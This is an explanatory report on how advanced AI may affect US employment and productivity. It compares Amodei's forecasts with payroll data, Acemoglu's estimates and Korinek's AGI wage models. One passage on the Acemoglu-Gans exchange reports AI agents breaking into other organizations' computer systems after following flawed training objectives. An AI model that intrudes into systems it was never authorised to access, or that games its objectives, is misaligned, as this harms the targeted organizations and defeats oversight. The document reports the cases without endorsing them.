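# Are economies and labor institutions ready for AGI? Where economists and AI company leaders disagree

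## What has Amodei predicted, and what do the jobs data show so far?

Economists and the heads of AI companies disagree about how much and how quickly advanced AI will affect employment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the best-known warning in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, expects a far smaller effect. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 1 percent to productivity over a decade. Anton Korinek, an economist who now also works at Anthropic, models outcomes ranging from small effects to a transformed economy. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, attributes the spread of forecasts to several unknowns, including how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it, how much human labor it can replace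 and how well workers adapt. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the United States.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially any cognitive work a person can do. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and is the usual measure of technological progress. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the models economists use in this debate. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one, so people who stop looking are no longer counted as unemployed.

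### Amodei's forecasts since May 2025

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. US unemployment was a little above 4 percent when he spoke. It had peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. In a labor force of about 170 million, a rise to 10 percent would put roughly ten million more people out of work, and a rise to 20 percent about 27 million.

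Amodei based his prediction on AI's growing capabilities and how he expected employers to respond to them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, keep matching or beating people at more tasks, and companies are racing to build agents, which carry out work on their own. In 2025 people used AI mainly for augmentation, where it helps a worker do a task. Amodei expected use to shift toward automation, where AI does the task in the worker's place, in "as little as a couple of years or less." Employers would then recognize the savings at about the same time. Axios described the fear that they would stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and finally replace their existing workers. If that order is right, the first sign would be fewer job openings, with layoffs coming later.

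Axios printed no calculation behind either number. It gave no count of entry-level jobs, no adoption rate, and no estimate of how many new jobs might appear. A year later Anthropic wrote in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that some displacement may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology, "though we cannot say how much." It seems fair to treat the 50 percent and 10 to 20 percent figures as the judgment of someone who sees the technology early, not the output of an economic model.

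Amodei made a fuller argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Its central economic claim is that AI is a general substitute for human labor. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and people who lost one job moved to a neighboring one that used the same abilities. As Ojha explains the reasoning in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, someone pushed out of finance could move into consulting, operations or law. AI competes in all of those fields at the same time. It also competes for the new cognitive jobs that would normally appear. This is where Amodei departs furthest from the historical record, since by the Carnegie Endowment's figure, six in ten jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

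Coding models went from mediocre to very strong in a few years, and Amodei sees the same improvement across office work. He also warns in the essay that people with weaker general cognitive skills could then lose out in every profession at once, with no obvious field to retrain for. Ojha reports that Amodei raised the prospect of an underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people.

Amodei's January essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), predicts that AI will "disrupt" 50 percent of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, while AI "more capable than everyone" may arrive in only one to two years. The percentage is the same as in his original prediction, but the claim is weaker and harder to refute because a disrupted job can survive in another form. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported it as a prediction that half of those jobs would disappear. The five-year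 window also ends later, in January 2031 if counted from the essay's date, which is eight months after the original window ends.

By May 2026 Amodei was making a different argument. At an Anthropic event in New York, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job," and the remaining tenth expands to fill the working day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects the remark to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, if AI lets each lawyer do ten times as much work, legal services could get cheaper and more people could buy them, so the number of lawyers might hold steady or grow.

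Whether this preserves jobs depends on how much demand grows. A worker who handles only the last tenth of each job can finish ten jobs in the time that one used to take, so employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, half the workers are surplus. Amodei also cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the economy this way could bring "this big disruption." That speed would weaken the job-preserving effect he described, because customers need time to find new uses for a cheaper service and workers need time to move.

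A month later, Amodei returned to lasting losses in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he saw "a decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He suggested that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it replicates human cognition so broadly. He expected very fast growth alongside the job loss, with the economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality," and proposed wage insurance and income support. He also denied wanting to be a prophet of doom and said he had spoken up so that governments and firms could prepare. The June claim concerns how long job loss would last. Unlike the May 2025 claim about the size and timing of job loss, it gives no numbers or deadline to check against the data. Jassem (2026) reported in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that by September 2026 Anthropic was presenting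 three levels of disruption for the US job market.

In his latest statement, from December 2026, Amodei said employment risks may constrain how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, though he opposed a pause by the US industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). The Chinese financial outlet Gelonghui (格隆汇) reported in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) that he favored considering a global pause that each side could verify. He thought an agreement very unlikely but worth attempting.

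The heads of the other leading laboratories have been less specific about jobs. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has long stressed the gains, writing in a 2024 essay that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. By June 2026, Altman and Amodei had both turned from warning about unemployment toward talk of productivity and new opportunities, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 that drew on Business Insider. Business Insider linked the change to the companies' preparations to go public. In December 2026, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" that Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had backed the slowdown in AI that Amodei called for that September. They could support a slowdown without accepting Amodei's jobs forecasts.

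A company can gain both from describing its product as powerful enough to replace workers and from reassuring customers, regulators and investors, so its commercial motives are hard to infer from its statements. Lichtenberg left open whether Amodei's shift in May reflected new evidence or the political damage from his earlier language. The jobs data are a better guide to AI's effect on work than the tone of the statements.

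### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study, is the closest thing to a direct test of the entry-level warning. It uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for roughly one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). The newest version, from August 2026, follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of each occupation's work language models could take on, and divide them into five groups. They then compare people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include fields such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in the other three.

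Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Had the exposed group kept pace, its employment would be at 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent, a shortfall of 19 percent, which is the study's headline figure. The same measure was 15 percent in July 2025. The widely known 13 percent figure from the study's first version is not directly comparable, because it came from a regression that adjusts for shocks to particular firms. Experienced workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. This is a useful check, because a slump across whole occupations should have affected them too.

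The way the gap opened resembles the early stages of the sequence that Axios described. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. Employers changed base pay little, although the records omit bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed work. Employment declined in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, an occupation one standard deviation higher in automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. In occupations where people use Claude to complement their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for people over 40.

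These data do not show mass displacement. Across all ages, employment in the ADP sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it grew about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no economy-wide job loss from AI, and they describe the gap among young workers without claiming to have shown its cause.

Critics have offered several other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs alone could have reduced hiring. The Stanford team tested this by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Excluding computer occupations also made almost no difference,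 and adjusting for remote work left a decline of about 15 points. The interest-rate test is imperfect because the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. Still, the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is the more serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or the market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. When the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point decline shrinks to 9 points and is only weakly significant. In a second sample, of firms they could follow from 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reply that education may be one of the channels through which AI works. Language models are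 strongest at the codified knowledge that textbooks and courses teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of the effect of AI. The researchers also find the gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which would be unexpected if the cause affected only graduates. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the AI effect undetermined, and they treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range.

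The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others in 2020 and then fell back, so part of any later decline could be a return to normal. The Stanford team puts the total fall from the 2020 peak at about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal alone should have stopped at that level, which exposed occupations had reached by late 2022.

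The sample may be the weakest point. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average US firm, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The ADP records show a gap of 13 points for the comparable period. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and attribute part of it to revised population weights in the survey. These explanations reduce the problem but don't resolve it. Hiring of young people has changed at the firms ADP covers, but it is still unclear how far that change extends to the country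 as a whole.

### Unemployment, layoffs and missing hires

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. His July 2026 essay summarized 18 months of the company's research and was covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. The national unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, there was about one job opening for every unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

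McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, which are strong on some tasks and weak on neighboring ones. He found no occupation in which Claude handles all the tasks listed in the Labor Department's catalog. People still have to direct the system and catch its errors, and those who know their field get more out of it. These limits suggest that AI is not a general substitute for labor, at least for now. McCrory allowed for a more extreme outcome if AI begins to automate innovation itself, though not soon.

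In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no discernible disruption across the labor market. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than it had after the arrival of personal computers or the internet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding on total employment.

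McCrory's result is also compatible with the Stanford one because the two analyses measure different things, and he noted himself that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had softened. The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and separately lists those who have never worked. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer but never got a first job does not count as an unemployed programmer. Comparing unemployment across occupations therefore captures layoffs fairly well but mostly misses people who were never hired.

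The newest national figures show the same mixture of low unemployment and weak hiring. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's December article "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs." The government gets the rate from households and the payroll count from employers, which is one reason the two can diverge. Companies have blamed few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's December 2026 article "Goldman crunches the layoff math." That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out junior positions that companies never opened.

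Weak hiring of beginners can leave the unemployment rate almost unchanged, partly because beginners are few. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations when ChatGPT came out, so young people in exposed jobs were under 6 percent of the sample's workforce. Their employment fell by 11 percent, which removed about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. Growth in less exposed work made up for most of that loss, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, total employment would have been little more than 1 percent higher. Even if all these missing workers were looking for jobs, the national unemployment rate would be only about one percentage point higher.

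Many graduates who cannot find the jobs they want are not searching for work. One who cannot find work as a junior analyst may take a job in a shop and be counted as employed, or stay at university and leave the labor force. Hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 across age groups, a pattern economists call "low hire, low fire." It protects people who already have jobs at the expense of those trying to get one.

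The same arithmetic suggests that the entry-level job losses in Amodei's original forecast would not by themselves cause the unemployment he predicted. Suppose half of the exposed jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 vanished and nobody who lost one found other work. Employment would fall by less than 3 percent, and unemployment would rise from 4 percent to about 7. This estimate is rough because older people hold entry-level jobs too. But for unemployment to reach 10 percent, let alone 20, job losses would probably have to spread to experienced workers, whose employment in the exposed occupations has so far held up.

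## Why do Acemoglu and other economists expect smaller, slower effects?

Daron Acemoglu estimates what share of the economy's work AI will take on within ten years and how much cheaper it will make that work, then multiplies the two to forecast AI's effect on productivity. Because he expects both numbers to be small, he predicts that total factor productivity will be only 0.66 percent higher after a decade than it would be without AI. Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much.

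### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by people or machines. Running a clinic, for example, includes scheduling, reading scans, billing insurers and calming patients. AI might take over the billing and speed up the reading of scans without changing the rest. The effect on the clinic depends on how much of its total cost those two tasks represent and how far their cost falls.

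Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. If a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. The total gain is the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by their average cost saving. The theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. Acemoglu applies it to savings on existing kinds of work, so his estimate excludes gains from faster scientific discovery.

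Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks, weighted by their value, over a decade. Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, rated which tasks language models could speed up substantially. From their ratings, Acemoglu calculated that these exposed tasks make up about 20 percent of the economy. Svanberg and colleagues at MIT studied computer vision and found that, at the costs of the time, employers would profit from automating only 23 percent of the exposed work. Acemoglu applied that share to all exposed tasks for the whole decade, and 23 percent of 20 percent is 4.6 percent.

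The average cost saving of about 14 percent is based on two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by 14 percent. Acemoglu took the average, 27 percent, as the saving on labor. Labor makes up only about 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed work, and the rest goes to capital such as equipment and buildings, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Multiplying this by 4.6 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Jorgenson and Stiroh associated the information technology boom of the late 1990s with a jump of 0.6 points in annual TFP growth, so AI would take a decade to add roughly what that boom added in a year.

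Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that AI can learn easily, where a good result is easy to recognize and depends little on circumstances. Diagnosing a persistent cough and choosing a treatment is harder, because the right answer varies with the patient and nobody may find out whether another choice would have worked better. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since firms invest in the new technology. He puts the ten-year GDP gain at about 0.9 to 1.2 percent, or 1.4 to 1.6 percent if AI sets off an investment boom.

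The calculation measures productivity, and the 4.6 percent is not a share of jobs. A worker who loses a few tasks to AI may spend the time on others. Workers also may not share in a small gain in output, because Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor.

### How much depends on the inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows their inputs next to Acemoglu's. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor help lead the center.

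| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving on labor | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Most of the difference comes from the first two rows, which together make Aghion and Bunel's affected share of the economy about six and a half times Acemoglu's. The saving matters less because it can't exceed the whole labor cost. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks with no labor cost, TFP would rise by only about 2.5 percent. The formula gives a large effect only if AI spreads to many more tasks. The most cautious of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in 2026 gives a gain close to Acemoglu's, though over six years.

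The task share is also the most outdated part of Acemoglu's estimate. It combines ratings of what language models could do around 2023 with a profitability figure for computer vision at the prices of the time, and keeps the result fixed for a decade. AI has improved a great deal since. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that its newest model scored 41.3 percent and two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

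A score on this index cannot go straight into Acemoglu's formula. Freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy, and they come with a written brief and the files needed to do the work. The index also leaves out projects that depend on talking with the client. An employer whose AI fails on more than half of its assignments still has to pay someone who can tell which ones failed. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes it hard to defend a task share that stays at its 2023 level until the mid-2030s. If Acemoglu's low estimate turns out to be right, the more likely reason is that firms were slow to use AI's capabilities.

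### Capability and use

AI's diffusion, meaning its spread into actual use, has been much slower than the rise in its test scores. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. These figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, the bureau switched in November 2025 from asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function.

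The share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because most firms are tiny and larger ones are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption around the turn of the year at 18 percent of firms, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, a commentator's charts of the census data, shows that by August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI. Individuals report more use than their employers do. In a November 2025 survey cited by Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, about 41 percent of people said they used generative AI for work.

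These numbers are weaker evidence for Acemoglu's view than they may seem. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts the occasional email with a chatbot or runs its whole customer service on one, so the adoption rate is a poor measure of how many tasks AI has taken on. Adoption has also grown very fast at times. Allen found that under the old survey question, it rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, a pace that doubles the number of users in about 16 months. Growth seems to have slowed since then. Firms surveyed around the turn of the year expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, but by early May it had not gone above 20 percent.

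Slow diffusion could also mean that something other than AI explains part of the fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll records. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among early-career workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI.

When a firm adopts AI, the overall gain can be smaller than the time saved on one task, because the other steps still take as long as before. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog essay on the competing estimates, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and appear in court. Reorganizing a law firm or a hospital around faster drafting takes much longer than buying the software. Economists often compare this with electrification, where factories took decades to change their layouts and get the full benefit.

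### What Acemoglu thinks now

Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he rejected Amodei and Sam Altman's prediction that widespread automation would arrive in the next few years. Two months later, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave his estimate as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over ten years. That figure is probably old, since it matches the lower estimate in the April 2024 draft of his paper. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted the draft's upper estimate at the time as 0.71 percent. Acemoglu revised both figures slightly before publication.

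Acemoglu makes his fullest recent argument in a July 2026 essay. He expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He accepts that AI's results in coding and radiology are remarkable, but says they come from laboratory conditions, where the context is clear. He thinks AI is still far from the reliability and breadth needed to automate a whole job. He gives the example of the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers still got little from the technology for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems.

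The example shows that a technical breakthrough can go largely unused, though speech recognition may be a weak guide to AI. Dictation software did one thing, and each new use needed its own product, whereas a language model can do many kinds of work through one interface that hundreds of millions of people already know how to use. Acemoglu's point about reliability seems stronger, because a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about a third of the time.

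Acemoglu returned to reliability in October 2026, in a series of questions about AI that he posted on Twitter and the economist Joshua Gans answered. In the first, reproduced in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he suggested that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence." He had in mind recent cases in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems. He suspects the agents were following training measures that could never fully capture what their makers wanted, and that such systems will malfunction more often as people demand more of them. If he is right, employers will be slow to let AI do important work unsupervised.

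Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry of AI safety researchers. He objected most to Acemoglu's remedy of confining AI to safe domains, arguing that it would leave experiments to a few organizations and slow the discovery of good uses. Gans would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people. Despite his low productivity forecast, Acemoglu wrote in the exchange that he considers AI "potentially very important and transformative" and wants democratic institutions to decide its direction. In the July essay he warned that the industry's fixation on automation could worsen unemployment and inequality, and he favored tools that help workers, such as software that predicts where a teacher's students will struggle.

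### New work, and whether coding is typical

David Autor has a different reason to doubt that AI will make workers redundant. Technology creates work as well as removing it, and some of the new work requires expertise that did not exist before. In a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* debate with Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek, he said he did not expect a world where human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how "have no economic value," according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*

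In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) examine what happens to the tasks that remain after automation. If a machine takes over the simple parts of a job, the rest demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people qualify and wages fall, though employment may grow. Computers took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work, leaving fewer, better-paid clerks, and the difficult parts of inventory clerks' work. The number of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to who will lose from it. Autor and Thompson's scenarios include one in which human labor becomes obsolete.

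New work also has to reach the people who need it. Autor found that new kinds of jobs in the United States since the Second World War went mainly to young, skilled workers, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026). Hiring in AI-exposed occupations has been weakest for this group, so a recovery in their hiring would be an early sign that the old pattern still holds. Autor thinks the outcome depends on how employers use AI. In health care, they could use it to automate jobs or to let staff with less training take on more demanding tasks.

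Gimbel, whose team at the Yale Budget Lab found no disruption across the labor market in 2025, argued in the same debate that coding is a poor model for other work. This challenges Amodei's expectation that AI will improve across office work as it has in software. Code is unusually favorable because AI companies can train on huge amounts of it, and a computer can run a program and check within seconds whether it works. There is no such test for a marketing plan or a personnel decision, which makes them close to what Acemoglu means by hard-to-learn tasks. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against Gimbel, because many of its projects involve design, video or architecture, and progress on them shows that AI is improving beyond code. But the index covers finished products that a reviewer can inspect, and much office work consists of coordinating with other people and deciding what to do.

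### What economists and AI experts expect

Published estimates differ so much that it is hard to tell which is typical. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) therefore surveyed economists and others about the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sample had 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public. Respondents answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

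The researchers described three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, which goes beyond AGI because it includes physical work. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and the researchers asked respondents to bear in mind that adoption might lag. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent.

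The median economist nonetheless expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year through 2050. That forecast takes everything into account, including the chance of rapid AI progress. If the rapid scenario came true, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year, which would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would.

Their forecasts for work are more worrying. In the rapid scenario, the labor force participation rate falls from about 62 percent to 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. The economists attributed roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest reflects an aging population. The low end of Amodei's unemployment forecast implies a similar number. But the economists spread the loss over 25 years and expected many of those affected to leave the labor force, so they forecast only 6 percent unemployment in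 the rapid scenario.

They mainly cited history to explain their caution. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Several added that power plants, chips and data centers take years to build, and that trade wars and falling immigration could offset part of the gain.

People who work on AI gave surprisingly similar answers to economists. The combined group of AI experts put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62 percent, against 61 percent for economists. The median employee of an AI company also forecast growth of about 2.5 percent. Karger and colleagues' pooled expert forecast for growth in the rapid scenario was around 4 percent, slightly above the economists' figure. The sample of company employees is small, and those who agreed to a long survey may not be typical. Still, the results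 suggest that Amodei's warning was well outside the usual view in his industry, at least in early 2026.

The survey closed in February, before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index, and economists might now give rapid progress more than a 14 percent chance. That alone would not bring their forecasts close to Amodei's, because even when they assumed rapid progress, their median growth forecast was only 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they have different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The economists were very uncertain about those effects. Under the rapid scenario, their 80 percent range for labor force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 percent to 61 percent, which is close to today's level.

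## What would have to happen for AGI to cause mass unemployment or lower wages?

Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that workers earn well today because labor is scarce, and that AGI would end that scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, the scarce input was land. Because its supply was fixed, the population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. With industrialization, machines and buildings multiplied much faster than people, so labor became the scarce input. Output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it.

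With AGI, a firm that needs more work done could add computing power instead of hiring. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical job would follow soon after. Labor would then be reproducible, as capital already is, and a worker could charge no more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. He made the same case in his June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, *Transformative AI*.

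A common objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Korinek accepts the principle but replies that it doesn't determine how much people's work will be worth. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, but the engine destroyed most of their economic value. Even so, he expects some demand for human work to remain. Laws, distrust of machines and unwritten know-how would protect jobs for a while, and people may keep preferring human therapists, athletes and clergy for much longer.

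How far automation can go depends partly on whether human work has a maximum complexity. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) built three scenarios around this question. In the business-as-usual scenario there is no maximum, so people displaced from simple tasks keep moving into harder ones, as they have for two centuries. In the other two there is a maximum, and AI reaches it in about 20 years or about 5. The faster one would bring AGI by the end of 2028. These timelines are the ends of a range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023. Korinek was highly uncertain and gave each of the three scenarios more than a 10 percent chance.

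### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how these scenarios would affect wages. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so a large supply of one is of little use without the others.

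When a machine takes over a task, the economy produces more, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people. But the displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, and each worker adds less. The added demand outweighs the crowding at first, but not later. In one example, Korinek and Suh hold capital fixed at ten times the supply of labor. Wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent, reaching bottom when machines can do 91 percent. By then people have so few tasks to themselves that some must compete with machines directly, which pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine earns.

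But capital doesn't stay fixed. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, and the growing stock of machines makes human labor scarce again. Wages depend on a race between automation, which lowers them, and investment, which raises them. In the model's business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows about 2 percent a year, and wages keep pace. In the model, wages would grow even faster in the long run if that share shrank by up to 9 percent a year. Past that point investment starts to fall behind, and above 18 percent wages collapse. These thresholds are illustrative, but they imply that wages can avoid collapse even under very fast automation, as long as some tasks always require people.

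If machines become able to do every task, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly at first and fall before machines can do everything, while output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh add a fourth case, in which AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as cognitive jobs, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up, which would be too late for many older workers.

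In one extension of the model, production also needs land or minerals in fixed supply, and wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. In another, AI speeds up research, which raises all incomes, including wages.

Nobody in this model is unemployed, because pay falls until everyone has work. Mass unemployment also requires that pay adjusts slowly or that workers cannot move easily to the jobs that remain.

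### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Both obstacles appear in the model of the US economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. The company's Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, leads Anthropic's studies of transformative AI. Anthropic credits the model to its economics team in *What will our economic future look like?*, an online tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions. Acemoglu, Autor and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

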